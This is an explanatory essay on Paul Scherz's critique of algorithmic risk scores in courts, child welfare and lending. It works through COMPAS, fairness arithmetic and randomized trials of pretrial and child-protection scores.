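# Paul Scherz's critique of algorithmic risk assessment in criminal justice, welfare and finance

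## Who Paul Scherz is and how a risk score works

Courts, child-protection offices and lenders use risk scores to help decide how to treat people. A risk score is a number or grade that estimates how likely a person is to do or suffer something, and a computer calculates it from records of other people. Judges consult scores for recidivism, or reoffending, which is usually measured by new arrests or convictions. Paul Scherz, a Catholic moral theologian, criticises the wider practice of algorithmic governance, which uses computed predictions to steer people's behaviour or decide how to treat them. His central objection is that such prediction treats people as members of a population and ignores their reason and free will.

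Scherz worked as a scientist before he became a theologian. His curriculum vitae (Scherz, 2024) lists a doctorate in genetics from Harvard in 2005, papers on the growth of limbs and heart valves, and a doctorate in moral theology from the University of Notre Dame in 2014. He taught at the Catholic University of America until 2023, spent a year at the University of Virginia, and since 2024 has been Our Lady of Guadalupe Professor of Theology at Notre Dame. He also chairs the programme of a technology ethics laboratory that Notre Dame runs with IBM, according to the university's staff profile, *Paul Scherz*. He belongs to the AI Research Group, made up of North American theologians, philosophers and ethicists working under the Vatican's Centre for Digital Culture, and was one of four editors of its first book, *Encountering Artificial Intelligence* (Gaudet, Herzfeld and colleagues, 2024). The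 book is joint work, so the positions the group takes in it are not necessarily his own.

His interest in risk began in the laboratory. In *'Predictions of future danger'*, an interview with Camosy for the Catholic news site The Pillar, he said that during his research career he saw genetics turn gradually from finding cures towards predicting disease, though the search for cures remained a major part of the field. His example was the report a customer gets from a DNA-testing company such as 23andMe, which might show a 2% higher risk of colon cancer and a 5% lower risk of diabetes. Such knowledge can lead to drastic steps, as when women with a genetic risk of breast cancer have both breasts removed before any disease appears. Where no preventive step exists, as with genetic risk for Alzheimer's disease, the knowledge makes people more anxious.

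Scherz had planned a narrow project on genetic risk. Then he noticed that much of ordinary medicine tries to control risk factors that are not themselves diseases, such as high cholesterol. He began to "see risk analysis everywhere", including in finance, insurance, public policy and ecology, and in social media, where companies predict what their users will do. In the same interview, he credits risk analysis with "tremendous good", especially when governments introduce new medicines or start large projects. But he worries about overconfidence in these tools and about their spread into private life.

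The writings and talks that bear most on risk scores are these:

- Davis and Scherz (2019), in *Persons without Qualities*, an issue of the journal *Social Research*, gathered essays on algorithms and human judgment, including one by Scherz on biomedical research.
- Scherz, in *Tomorrow's Troubles* (2022), set out his full argument about risk, anxiety and prudence, which in the tradition of Thomas Aquinas is the virtue of judging well what to do in a particular case for a good end.
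- *Data Ethics, AI, and Accompaniment* (2022), an article by Scherz in *Theological Studies*, concerns health systems that use data to pick out expensive patients for early help.
- Scherz (2024), in *AI as Person, Paradigm, and Structure*, also in *Theological Studies*, offered notes towards a general ethics of AI.
- On 12 November 2025 Scherz spoke to the US Catholic bishops in Baltimore about the promise and dangers of AI, an address that Christian (2025) reported in *AI offers the church an ‘evangelical opportunity,’ scholar tells U.S. bishops*.

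### From records to a grade

Software now produces risk assessments, but they have been used in American criminal justice since at least the 1930s, according to *Risk Assessment*, an explainer from the US criminal justice news site The Appeal. For decades the assessments were clinical, meaning that a psychologist, social worker or probation officer formed a judgment of the person. An actuarial assessment replaces that judgment with a statistical model.

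Part of the case for the switch comes from experiments such as one by the psychologist Theodore Sarbin in 1943. *Supervising Automated Decisions* (2023), a chapter in a Cambridge University Press volume on AI in banking and government, recounts the experiment. Sarbin compared two ways of predicting the grades of 162 first-year college students. One was a formula that used only a student's high school rank and aptitude test score. The other was the judgment of college counsellors, who also had interviews, personality tests and their own impressions. The formula was slightly more accurate. Its two inputs accounted for 31% of the variation in the students' actual grades but 49% of the variation in the counsellors' predictions, so the counsellors gave too much weight to those two numbers and made no systematic use of everything else they knew.

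A modern tool extends the same idea to more inputs. The developer starts with a table of earlier people, one row for each, which holds their features and the outcome that followed. With only two features, age and number of prior arrests, the calculation could be as simple as this:

score = (*a* × age) + (*b* × prior arrests)

Here *a* and *b* are weights. Training the model means finding the weights that make the scores match the known outcomes as closely as possible. If police rearrest older people less often, for instance, *a* will be negative, and each extra year of age will lower the score. The developer then keeps the weights fixed, and the program uses them to score new people whose outcomes are not yet known.

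COMPAS, short for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions, is the best-known tool of this kind in American courts. It is a family of programs from Equivant, formerly Northpointe, with separate scales for general and violent recidivism. Corrections departments first used it to manage their cases, and its use in sentencing came later. *Supervising Automated Decisions* describes the inputs as the defendant's answers to a questionnaire, the assessing official's observations, and records such as criminal history. The questions cover how hard the defendant finds it to get a job above the minimum wage and what grades he usually got in school. Equivant acknowledges in its own materials that answers like these correlate strongly with poverty and unstable housing. The workings are a trade secret, so the defendant and the judge see the score but not how it was calculated.

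Each scale gives a grade from 1 to 10, where 10 is the highest risk. The makers of COMPAS define recidivism as rearrest within two years, but The Appeal points out that rearrest is only a loose measure of reoffending. Many crimes lead to no arrest, police arrest people who have done nothing, and the chance of arrest depends partly on where police patrol. Judges can also mistake a grade for a percentage. The federal courts use a different tool, the Pretrial Risk Assessment, which sorts defendants into five levels. Fewer than 20% of the people at level 5 face a new charge while on release, but a judge might reasonably suppose that the level means an 80 to 100% chance of trouble.

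The judge receives the grade as part of a longer pre-sentence report. After a drive-by shooting in La Crosse, Wisconsin, in 2013, Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. His report included his COMPAS scores, and the judge cited them in sentencing him to six years in prison and five of extended supervision. Loomis objected, among other things, that the score had denied him an individualised sentence. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected his appeal in 2016. It held that a judge may weigh a COMPAS score with other evidence as long as the score is not the determinative factor, and it encouraged courts to disagree with the prediction where necessary. The decision therefore formally remains the judge's, and departing from a score's recommendation is usually called an override.

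Scores elsewhere differ in what goes into them and who acts on them. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool predicts harm to children by their caregivers, using details that a call screener enters for each report of possible maltreatment (Boston Review, 2024). Child-welfare staff use the score when deciding whether to investigate a family, long before a judge is involved.

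Lenders use credit scores to decide whether to make a loan and on what terms. The London Review of Books describes the three-digit "Sesame score" of the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba, whose variables include a customer's academic degrees. Because the score itself sets the terms, a lender can automate the whole decision, leaving no person to make the final decision as a judge does.

### What a score of 40% leaves open

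Take a man who comes before a court with certain recorded features: his age, his prior arrests, his schooling. Suppose the developer's records hold 1,000 earlier defendants with the same features, and police rearrested 400 of them within two years. His score is 400 divided by 1,000, or 40%. (A real tool seldom finds 1,000 exact matches. It uses its weights to estimate the rate from people who resemble him in part.)

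The 40 per cent figure is reliable information about the group. It is the group's base rate, the share of a group in which the predicted event occurs, and with 1,000 cases chance alone would rarely shift it by more than about three percentage points. If policing and circumstances stay the same, a court that releases another 1,000 such men should expect roughly 400 rearrests, while a court that detains them all will hold about 600 men who would not have been rearrested. A county needs this kind of figure to decide how many supervision officers to hire.

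The court learns much less about the man himself. The records don't show whether police will rearrest him, so the court can't tell whether he belongs with the 400 or the 600. More data of the same type would not help. With a million matching defendants, the court would know the rearrest rate to within about a tenth of a percentage point, but it would be no closer to knowing whether police will rearrest this man.

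The figure also depends on which features somebody chose to record. Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 men had steady jobs, and that police rearrested 40 of those 200 and 360 of the other 800. The rearrest rate is then 20% for the men with steady jobs and 45% for the rest. If the man being scored has a steady job, his score drops from 40% to 20% when the developer adds employment to the model, although nothing in his life has changed. Both figures are correct, because each is the rate for a group he belongs to. The form may never record other facts, such as that he has stopped drinking or that his brother has offered him a room in another city.

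The 40% is still relevant to him. *Supervising Automated Decisions* gives the example of the Covid-19 pandemic, when governments and doctors often gave patients with respiratory conditions priority for vaccines because of statistics about other people with those conditions. Few would call that unjust. On this view, an individualised decision can draw on facts about other people, provided it does not ignore relevant facts about the person concerned. To meet that standard, a judge who reads the 40% must also ask about the job and the brother.

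### Which tools Scherz discusses

Scherz does not devote a chapter or an article to recidivism, child-welfare or credit scores. The four chapters of *Tomorrow's Troubles* on governing other people cover general subjects, such as the changing meaning of probability and responsibility for risk. In a review of the book for Reading Religion, Mark Brians lists four "probabilistic mechanisms of control" that Scherz describes over about ten pages: nudging people towards preferred choices, building the desired behaviour into their surroundings, "social physics", and surveillance capitalism, the business of profiting from data about what people do. A library summary lists the book's fields as healthcare, genetics, social media, national security and finance.

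His worked examples come mostly from medicine and social media. He described to Camosy how YouTube and TikTok use a person's viewing history to arrange the next videos to keep the person on the site for as long as possible. Among the subjects of his articles, the most similar to a risk score is the hospital analytics in *Data Ethics, AI, and Accompaniment*. Scherz questions the view of many ethicists that these programmes are a way of putting the poor first, citing ethnographic studies that found an emphasis on efficiency, cost and constant evaluation of the patient. He allows that a hospital can run such a programme well. He was still working on medical prediction in April 2025, when he gave a webinar that Catholic Health World covered in *What are the risks of knowing more about risk?* (2025). That November he told the bishops that over-reliance on AI can lead to injustice in "hiring, health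 care, insurance and law", but in Christian's report of the address he names no particular tool in any of those fields.

Applying his argument to COMPAS therefore takes a nontrivial extra step. A video company predicts a viewer's behaviour in order to change it, and no official decides whether to act on the prediction. COMPAS gives its prediction to a judge, who may disregard it, so an objection to steering people does not automatically apply to informing a judge. The hospital programmes are a closer match, because they also use a computed ranking to pick out people, and somebody then has to decide how to treat them.

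## The argument that prediction treats persons as members of a population

Scherz traces the habit of deciding by probability to the 17th century. Before then, according to *Analyzing Anxiety*, Law & Liberty's review of *Tomorrow's Troubles*, people attributed unexpected events to chance or God's providence, and nobody could calculate how likely an event was. The French philosopher Blaise Pascal developed a method for calculating probabilities, in part by asking how two gamblers should divide the pot if their game ends early.

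Suppose the first player to win three rounds takes the pot, each round is an even bet, and one player leads two rounds to one. Two more rounds would settle the game, with four equally likely outcomes. The leader wins in three of the four, so the leader's fair share is three-quarters of the pot. The method lists all the possible futures and counts them.

Scherz thinks people now live this way. "To be rational now means to gamble," he writes, and one result is constant worry about things that may never happen. Calculating risk has also become a duty. If someone eats fatty food despite the risk, the authorities conclude that the person has chosen wrongly and needs re-educating. The second part of the book covers this step from calculating one's own risks to governing other people by calculation.

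### From probability to control

The argument has five steps:

1. Probability describes populations. It gives the rate at which something happens across many cases, leaves out each person's reasons and free choices, and cannot foresee what has never happened before.
2. Modern institutions have to control risk, so they need people to behave predictably.
3. Those who govern therefore treat people as "objects of prediction and control" and not as subjects with reason and free will.
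4. Where people remain unpredictable, institutions change their surroundings until they become predictable.
5. This disempowers the people governed, and it rests on a false view of what a person is.

Scherz grounds his argument in the theological claim that people who stop trusting God try to guarantee the future themselves, and so come to treat others as things to manage. Readers who don't share his faith can still accept much of the argument, and some secular philosophers of law reach similar conclusions.

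According to Law & Liberty's summary, Scherz argues that two rival styles of government both treat the individual as merely part of a predictable population. Under managerial government, experts in public offices and companies limit risk by directing what people do. Neoliberal government leaves risk to markets and individuals, and people who start with little can lose badly.

Scherz draws on the 20th-century Catholic theologian Romano Guardini to explain the harm to the person. Someone who feels responsible for every possible future gives up his freedom, which becomes "more and more ensnared by automatic responses". Scherz regards the view of the person behind such systems as demonic. The description of lost freedom could also fit a judge who follows a risk score because nobody will blame him for it, though Scherz is not writing about judges here.

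Scherz's inference that controlling risk requires predictable people is open to doubt. A life insurer with 100,000 customers, each with a 1% chance of dying within the year, can expect about 1,000 deaths. If the deaths are independent, the actual number will seldom differ from that by more than about 60. The insurer can therefore set its premiums without changing how any customer lives. An institution has a reason to interfere only when it wants a different total or has to decide about one person. A court often has both reasons, so Scherz's argument fits courts better than it fits insurance.

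### Four means of control

Nudging means arranging a choice so that most people take the option the planner prefers, though they can still choose another. For example, an employer can enrol new staff in a pension and let them opt out. Scherz calls nudging "biopolitical", a word the philosopher Michel Foucault used for power over the life and health of populations. He accepts that the aims can be harmless, and gave Camosy the examples of getting people to eat vegetables or invest for retirement.

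The next method, which he calls depositing the will in the environment, leaves people less room for choice because they comply without deciding to. A speed bump, for example, slows a driver who has no intention of obeying the speed limit.

Social physics is the study of crowds through the data they leave behind, such as phone records. Its practitioners look for patterns in how people move and influence one another, then use those patterns to change how the group behaves. Under surveillance capitalism, a company profits from predicting its users, so it also profits from making them easier to predict.

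A court score does not fit neatly under any of these headings, and Scherz does not make the comparison himself. Its method is closest to social physics, because it infers what one person will do from patterns among many. But the judge uses the score to decide about one defendant, not to shift the behaviour of a crowd. The score also resembles a nudge to the judge, since a grade of 9 in a pre-sentence report makes a harsh decision easier to defend but leaves the judge free to reject the grade. If the judge then orders an electronic tag and a curfew, those conditions do build a will into the defendant's surroundings.

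A child-welfare score likewise influences the official who screens the call, and the family may never learn of it. Credit scores come closest to controlling the person scored, because borrowers find out what raises a score and change their habits to raise it.

### What a judge can do that a score cannot

Scherz also argues that people and programs reach their conclusions differently. In remarks reported in The Catholic Register's *Theologian warns against AI's false comforts*, he said that humans "don't think through statistical inference" and that AI programs do not understand the meaning of the symbols they manipulate. A sentencing program can process the fact that a man is unemployed, but a judge who learns that he left his job to nurse his mother can see that his unemployment may count in his favour.

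In the journal issue he edited with Davis, Scherz argues that data-driven biology has disappointed since the Human Genome Project partly because researchers misunderstood the role of human judgment and tacit knowledge, which people use but cannot put into words. Another contributor, following Aristotle, argues that many of the things a moral decision depends on, including the context and even the standard to judge by, cannot be quantified.

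A judge can also listen to the defendant's reasons, which Scherz says predictive models ignore. Geddes (2022), in *The Death of the Legal Subject*, writes that a defendant's reasons for staying out of trouble come to matter less in court than the statistical features he shares with past reoffenders. Geddes also points out that the law assumes an open future, because a choice means little if its outcome is already settled. A man who tells the court that he has stopped drinking is asking the judge to treat that change as his own doing.

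Finally, Scherz argues that probability can rank possible outcomes but cannot supply a goal worth pursuing. A recidivism score covers one kind of harm and doesn't determine how much a possible rearrest should count against the job a man will lose in jail or the care his children need. Detention can lower one risk while raising several others. Scherz made a related point to Camosy about Covid-19, saying that closing schools may have slowed the disease but did disastrous harm to children.

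None of this leads Scherz to reject risk figures. He wants officials to use them as "an aid to deliberation".

### The 2008 financial crisis

In finance, Scherz mainly objects that people trusted the tools too much. He told Camosy that one of the many causes of the 2008 crisis was a belief that analytic tools had mastered the risk of loss. That confidence encouraged heavy borrowing, and the system collapsed when something unexpected happened.

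The underlying weakness is that a model can learn only from the past. In *Predicting the Future*, a lecture on credit, college admissions and criminal justice, Rona-Tas (2020) explains why the usual test of a model can hide this. The developer builds the model on half of the records and checks it on the other half. Both halves come from the same period, so a good result shows that the model has found a pattern in that period. Using the model to forecast depends on the unstated assumption that the pattern will last. A model that fits the past very closely may also have learned chance features of the data, which is called overfitting.

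Borrowing magnifies the error. Suppose a bank's records cover ten years of rising house prices, in which 2% of its borrowers defaulted. A borrower who lost his job in those years could usually sell the house and repay the loan. Encouraged by the low default rate, the bank funds every $100 of loans with $96 of borrowed money and $4 of its own. The bank loses half the loan when a borrower defaults, so a 2% default rate costs it $1 per $100 lent. Then house prices fall across the country, selling the house no longer clears the debt, and 10% of borrowers with the same credit scores default. The bank now loses $5 per $100 lent, which is more than the $4 it put in, so it is insolvent.

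Scherz connects this weakness to his argument about persons. Free people do new things, which a model built on old records cannot predict. An institution that depends on the model's forecasts therefore has a motive to discourage people from doing anything new.

A recidivism score can go out of date in the same way, for instance when police change whom they arrest. But the consequences are different, because a court's mistakes fall on one defendant at a time and a developer can recalculate the weights. The 2008 crisis also does not show that human judgment would have done better, since a banker whose whole career fell in years of rising prices would have had the same gap in experience. It is a better argument for keeping reserves and distrusting precise forecasts than for replacing models with people.

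### Control or information?

A prediction can inform the person who receives it without giving them power over anyone. A doctor who learns that a patient has a 30% risk of a stroke gains no power over the patient, and the two of them can discuss what to do. Scherz's book describes someone who refused to override an algorithm's advice, with tragic results, but one case cannot show how common such deference is. Officials do not always defer. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) studied transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that the workers disregarded scores in the middle of the range.

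The distinction matters less to the defendant, because the judge can still jail him even if a score only informs the decision. Courts had that power long before risk scores existed. The reasons for using it have changed and now include what other people did, so the word "control" does not describe what is new.

The *Law & Liberty* review raises a different doubt, about Scherz's alternative, which it finds most helpful as a guide for individuals. It argues that whole societies have had three basic arrangements, based on planning, markets or tradition. In its view, Scherz's approach has value if it balances the first two, but most Americans would find an altogether new path too strange to understand. This is a fair worry about his remedy, but it doesn't refute his diagnosis. It also matters in practice, because a county with thousands of reports of child maltreatment needs some way to decide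 which to look at first. Moon, who wrote *Review of Tomorrow’s Troubles* (2026) for the *Journal of Moral Theology*, is a colleague of Scherz in the AI Research Group.

### Judges generalise too

The most serious objection is that judgments which seem to concern one person also depend on generalisations, as the legal scholar Frederick Schauer argued in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003). This weakens the contrast between scores and individual judgment. A court believes an eyewitness because people who see something clearly, at close range, usually report it correctly. A judge may take it as good news that a defendant's brother has offered him a room in another city, because she believes that men who get away from their old companions tend to stay out of trouble.

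If Schauer is right, the judge and the program both reason from other people, and the program draws on many more of them. The program also tends to be more accurate. Rona-Tas cites a review of 136 studies that compared statistical models with trained experts on outcomes from school grades to recidivism. The experts were more accurate in only 6% of the studies. Sarbin's college counsellors, who relied heavily on two numbers, fit this pattern. Scherz's remark that humans do not think through statistical inference is therefore doubtful as a claim about psychology, at least when people make forecasts.

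Some defenders of statistical prediction go further and argue that if an expert can say what she knows that the model lacks, the developer can add it as another variable. That works for facts that recur, such as employment, but it works for the brother's offer only if the records contain enough similar offers to estimate their effect. A judge can at least take a rare fact into account, though she may give it the wrong weight.

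A better reply is that all evidence involves generalising, but only some of it depends on what the person did. Geddes gives the example of a concert where 99% of the audience got in without a ticket. If statistics were enough for a conviction, a court could convict someone who had bought a ticket, and her decision to buy it would have made no difference.

In another example, a ride-hailing car injures a pedestrian. In one version, an eyewitness who is right 80% of the time says it was an Uber. In the other, there is no witness, but 80% of ride-hailing cars in the area are Ubers. The probability that the car was an Uber is the same either way, yet the eyewitness's testimony seems a more legitimate basis for holding Uber liable. If the car had been a Lyft, the witness would probably have said so, but Uber's market share would still have been 80%. Geddes adds that if courts relied on market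 share, Lyft would have little reason to drive safely, because Uber would pay for Lyft's accidents.

The reply works well for questions of guilt, but a recidivism score concerns an offence that nobody has yet committed. No witness can report on it, so everyone has to reason from the past and from other people. The preference for evidence that the person can alter still applies. Jorgensen (2021), in *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law*, notes that older risk tools used only fixed facts, such as age at first arrest. Many later tools add facts that reflect present conduct, such as current drug use or the time since the last offence. Geddes recalls that the first tool for predicting parole violations, from 1927, counted the race or nationality of the prisoner's father.

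Other philosophers base the right to individual treatment on respect. Jorgensen quotes Ronald Dworkin's view that detaining someone on a statistical prediction, however accurate, denies his claim to equal respect. Antony Duff argues that the state must presume a citizen harmless until his own criminal conduct shows otherwise. These arguments are the nearest secular counterparts to Scherz's, and they are strong when the person has not yet been convicted, as in bail decisions. Jorgensen observes that Duff's presumption gives much less protection after a conviction. That limit applies to Eric Loomis, who had pleaded guilty before the judge cited his COMPAS scores.

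Jorgensen also argues that officials may not seriously harm a person based on a belief that one more fact could easily overturn. The man in the earlier example had a score of 40%, which fell to 20% once the developer recorded his steady job. A court that jailed him on the first score would have acted on such a belief. The requirement applies to judges as well as programs, and in practice it means that the court must look for the missing facts before it acts.

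Jorgensen reaches a narrower conclusion than Scherz. Jorgensen accepts statistical prediction in principle, provided that people can know which facts count against them and can act to avoid them. The burdens must also fall fairly, or else the people who bear them must receive benefits that outweigh them. COMPAS does badly by this standard because its formula is secret and one of its questions is about school grades. Jorgensen thinks the standard rules out the most common uses of scores for bail and street crime but might allow scores to be used against white-collar crime.

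Even with these replies, Schauer's objection defeats the claim that reasoning from a population is itself an insult to the person, because a judge who refused to generalise could not make a forecast at all. Scherz has a stronger argument that a court owes a defendant a hearing. There the defendant can dispute which comparison fits him, explain what has changed and commit to a plan, and the judge can answer him. Scherz's point about ends also holds, since even with a perfect forecast of rearrest, a judge would still have to weigh a possible offence against the defendant's liberty.

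## What studies of deployed scores show about bias and human judgment

In his address to the US bishops in November 2025, Scherz made two claims that research on deployed tools can test. He said that AI can "accentuate preexisting relationships of injustice". According to Christian, he explained that results can be biased because the training data leave out minorities, and that past injustices embedded in the data make the problem worse. He also warned that over-reliance on AI can lead to injustice. The two claims need separate tests because the harm a score does depends on how officials use it as well as on whether it is biased, and even a fairly accurate score can do harm if they follow it blindly.

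In *The Promise and Pitfalls of AI in Contemporary Life*, the seventh chapter of *Encountering Artificial Intelligence*, the AI Research Group argues more broadly that automating public services can speed up the marginalisation of the most vulnerable. Software that assesses people in bulk is used mostly on the poor, while the well-off still deal with a human being. For instance, states track when and where families use their electronic benefit cards. Officials justify this as a way to stop fraud, but the group thinks it stigmatises the poor. Its discussion of the courts relies mainly on a well-known dispute about COMPAS.

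### COMPAS in Broward County

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared the COMPAS scores of about 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with their later arrest records. Among the Black defendants who stayed free of new arrests for two years, 45% had received a medium or high score. The figure for white defendants was 23%. The opposite error fell more often on white defendants: 48% of those whom police did rearrest had received a low score, against 28% of the Black defendants. (The group's chapter says that Black people were "more than twice as likely" to get a false high score, but ProPublica's figures give a ratio slightly below two.)

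Northpointe, as the maker of COMPAS was then called, replied that ProPublica had chosen the wrong measure. A judge needs to know what a score means, so the company looked at predictive value, the share of flagged people who go on to reoffend. This was similar for Black defendants (63%) and white defendants (59%).

The group says in a footnote that the company's challenge "merely confirms" how hard it is to keep complex algorithms unbiased. But the same disagreement would arise with a tool simple enough to work out on paper, so complexity isn't the cause.

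Suppose a tool flags 60% of the reoffenders in each of two groups, and 60% of the people it flags reoffend. The groups differ only in their base rates, which are 50% and 30%.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Reoffenders | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffenders flagged | 300 | 180 |
| Total flagged | 500 | 300 |
| Flagged, but do not reoffend | 200 | 120 |
| False positive rate | 200 of 500 = 40% | 120 of 700 = 17% |

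To a judge, a flag indicates the same chance of reoffending in both groups, but people who will not reoffend are more than twice as likely to be flagged if they are in Group A. Group A has more reoffenders, so the tool flags more people there and makes more mistakes. Those mistakes also fall on a smaller number of people who will not reoffend.

The general relation, where *p* is the base rate, *v* the predictive value and *c* the share of reoffenders flagged, is:

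false positive rate = *c* × (1 − *v*)/*v* × *p*/(1 − *p*)

If *c* and *v* are the same for both groups, the group with the higher base rate must have the higher false positive rate, unless the tool never flags anyone wrongly. A developer could set a stricter threshold for Group A until the false positive rates matched. A flag would then mean a higher risk in Group A than in Group B, and the tool would miss more of Group A's reoffenders.

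ProPublica and Northpointe could therefore both be right. ProPublica's measure seems more important for judging injustice, because it counts the people who may lose their liberty needlessly. But the same arithmetic applies to a judge who forecasts from experience, so a tool's unequal false positive rates do not show that judges would have been fairer without it.

### Injustice in the records

The Broward dispute also didn't address the deeper problem of bias in arrest records, because both sides checked the scores against arrests. Suppose that 400 of every 1,000 people in each of two neighbourhoods commit a new offence. Police patrol one neighbourhood heavily and arrest 300 of the 400, but they arrest only 200 in the other. The recorded reoffending rates are then 30% and 20%. A model trained on these records will rate people in the first neighbourhood as one and a half times as risky, and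 an auditor who checks the scores against the same arrests will find nothing wrong.

To detect this kind of bias, an auditor needs another measure of the outcome. The group's chapter describes a health care case in which researchers had one. An algorithm was meant to find high-risk patients for extra care, but its designers had defined risk as likely cost. Black patients had historically received less care, so their care had cost less, and the algorithm directed more help to white patients than to Black patients with similar health needs. This is good evidence for Scherz's claim about past injustice. It also shows that the bias can come from the choice of what to predict, which a developer can change.

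The economists Laura Blattner and Scott Nelson found that US credit scores predict default less precisely for minority and low-income borrowers than for others. This was mainly because these borrowers' credit files contain less useful information, and a better formula would not have helped much. Blattner and Nelson estimated that equally precise scores would remove about half of the gap in mortgage approvals.

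Noisy credit data can lead a lender to reject good borrowers from one group even when two groups repay equally well. Suppose 10% of borrowers default in each of two groups of 1,000, and a lender accepts anyone whose risk is below 5%. In one group, detailed files let the lender separate 500 people with a 2% risk from 500 with an 18% risk, and lend to the first 500. In the other group, the files have too little information to distinguish between borrowers, so everyone is scored at 10% and the lender rejects all 1,000, including the safe ones.

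This fits Scherz's remark about missing minorities only loosely, since the data includes these people but has too little information about each of them. The obvious remedy is to collect more, such as records of rent payments, but that is in tension with his worries about surveillance.

Audits like these can show that a tool burdens one group more than another. They cannot settle Scherz's objection that the tool judges each defendant by the records of other people, because that would be true even if its error rates were identical for every group. An auditor who has only scores and outcomes also cannot tell whether the score changed the official's decision, since that requires an experiment.

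### A pretrial score in Dane County

Researchers from Harvard's Access to Justice Lab ran a randomized trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. Soon after an arrest there, a court official called a commissioner decides whether to release the person on a signature bond, which requires no money, or to demand cash bail. In a random half of hearings, the commissioner and the lawyers on both sides could see the Public Safety Assessment. This tool uses criminal history, current charge and age, but not race or gender, to grade the risks of missing court and of new crime from 1 to 6. It also has a separate warning flag for violence. A formula then turns the results into a recommendation.

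*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) summarises the final results, which show a modest effect on decisions. Among people with a grade of 5 for new crime, 45% got a signature bond when the commissioner could see the assessment and 58% when the commissioner could not. New criminal activity did not change significantly, occurring in 28% of all cases with the assessment and 27% of those without it. Missed court dates, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not change significantly either.

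Griffin and colleagues suggest two explanations. The first is that the assessment sorted people poorly. People graded as high risk for missing court missed it only somewhat more often than those graded as low risk. The second is that bail seems to have had little influence on behaviour. They estimate that only about 5% of arrested people would misbehave if released on a signature bond but not if they had to post bail. If bail barely affects behaviour, even a much better forecast could do little to improve results.

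The judge in the trial often overrode the recommendations. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 cases from the interim data. The judge's decision differed from the recommendation in about 25% of cases when the judge could see it and in 30% when the judge could not. Most of these decisions were more lenient than the recommendation. The judge saw a recommendation of cash bail for 335 people and still gave 162 of them a signature bond.

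Seeing the recommendations did not make the judge's decisions more accurate. Ben-Michael and colleagues also estimated what would have happened if the court had followed the tool. Nobody can observe how a person who had to post bail would have behaved on a signature bond, so the researchers calculated the range of possible answers. Across that range, following the tool would have led to more unnecessary cash bail than the judge's decisions did, and the pattern was especially clear for non-white arrestees. Llama 3, a language model since overtaken by far stronger ones, was also harsher than the judge when given the same facts.

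These findings contradict a simple reading of Scherz's second claim, because the judge did not defer to the score and Griffin and colleagues found no loss of racial fairness. But they support the claim in its conditional form, because a court that had relied completely on the tool would have treated more people with unnecessary harshness. Even with the tool's modest effect, about 13 in every 100 people with a grade of 5 were required to put up money instead of signing a bond because of the assessment, and there was no reduction in crime in the county.

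This evidence comes from only one county, and the interim data cover a single judge. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), an early analysis of part of the data, contained hints that the assessment made the judge more lenient towards women and stricter with men it rated as risky. Researchers have since run a trial of the same assessment in Utah. For *Triage Score* (2026), they had all the information available to the judges, including the affidavits setting out the grounds for each arrest.

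### Child protection in Colorado

A child protection trial is more awkward for Scherz because the score seems to have helped. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) studied 4,681 children in a large Colorado county between November 2020 and March 2022. Each weekday morning, teams of about five social workers reviewed new reports of abuse or neglect and decided which families an investigator should visit. Investigators could visit only about 30% of the families.

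For a random half of households, the team could also see a score from 1 to 20 for each child. The score estimated how likely the agency was to remove the child from home within two years. A score of 15 meant a 14% chance, and a score of 20 meant 48%. The model used several hundred facts, mostly about the family's past contact with the agency. It left out race and the new allegation, which only the workers knew. A team member read the allegation aloud before anyone looked up the score.

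The workers wrote the score down in at least 73% of the cases where they could see it, but they did not follow it mechanically. Children with high scores were no more likely to get a visit than before, and the total number of visits stayed the same. But the teams picked different children at a given level of risk. Investigators found injuries more often on the children they visited, and the children the teams decided not to visit later had fewer hospital visits of the kinds associated with maltreatment.

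Overall, hospital admissions for injury fell by 21%, from about 17 to 13 per 100 children. That fall is just short of statistical significance at the usual threshold, but the result for a combined index of six kinds of hospital visit is significant. An earlier version of the paper reported a fall of 29%. Grimon and Mills measured harm with hospital records, which, unlike records of removals, are not a direct product of the agency's own decisions. This largely avoids the problem with the arrest data in Broward.

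The results on race also go against Scherz's expectation, though the evidence is limited. Without the score, Black children with below-median risk were 60 percentage points more likely to be investigated than other children with similar scores, a gap that largely disappeared with the score. But the sample included only 170 Black children, with as few as 23 in one of the groups compared. Differences in harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income shrank by half or more, but chance could explain those changes.

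A model trained on records that probably contain bias may therefore still have made decisions fairer, by correcting a different bias in the workers. The workers' judgment also corrected the scores. Grimon and Mills calculate that if the agency had chosen which children to investigate by highest score alone, it would have visited significantly more Hispanic and low-income families than the workers chose to visit on their own. Scherz's warning about over-reliance holds here too, but his warning about biased data needs a qualification, because the effect of a biased score depends on the judgment of the people using it.

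Other agencies may respond differently. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, ran a randomised trial with 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County. Supervisors who saw a score placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and gave them more services. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and the researchers found no sign that racial gaps had widened. The score influenced decisions more directly than in Colorado, and the decisions were more serious. Reports of maltreatment are a weaker measure than hospital records because they depend on who is watching the child.

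A trial can show whether people end up better off when officials have a score, but not whether those people had any say. In their chapter, the group illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Iris Marion Young, in which a company closes a plant and puts half a city out of work without consulting anyone. The citizens are angry that they had no part in the decision, and talk of compensation does not satisfy them. The group concludes that government by algorithm would be dehumanising even if it increased welfare and distributed it more fairly. Reducing injuries to children remains a very strong reason to use a score, though hospital records cannot measure the loss the group describes.

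### Patients chosen for their cost

Ethnographers can look for that kind of loss because they watch people at work and talk to them. Scherz uses their research in *Data Ethics, AI, and Accompaniment*, his article on hospital programmes for patients whose care is expensive. In it, he worries that constant evaluation and surveillance can undermine personal encounter and accompaniment (staying with someone through illness or hardship), two aims of Catholic health care.

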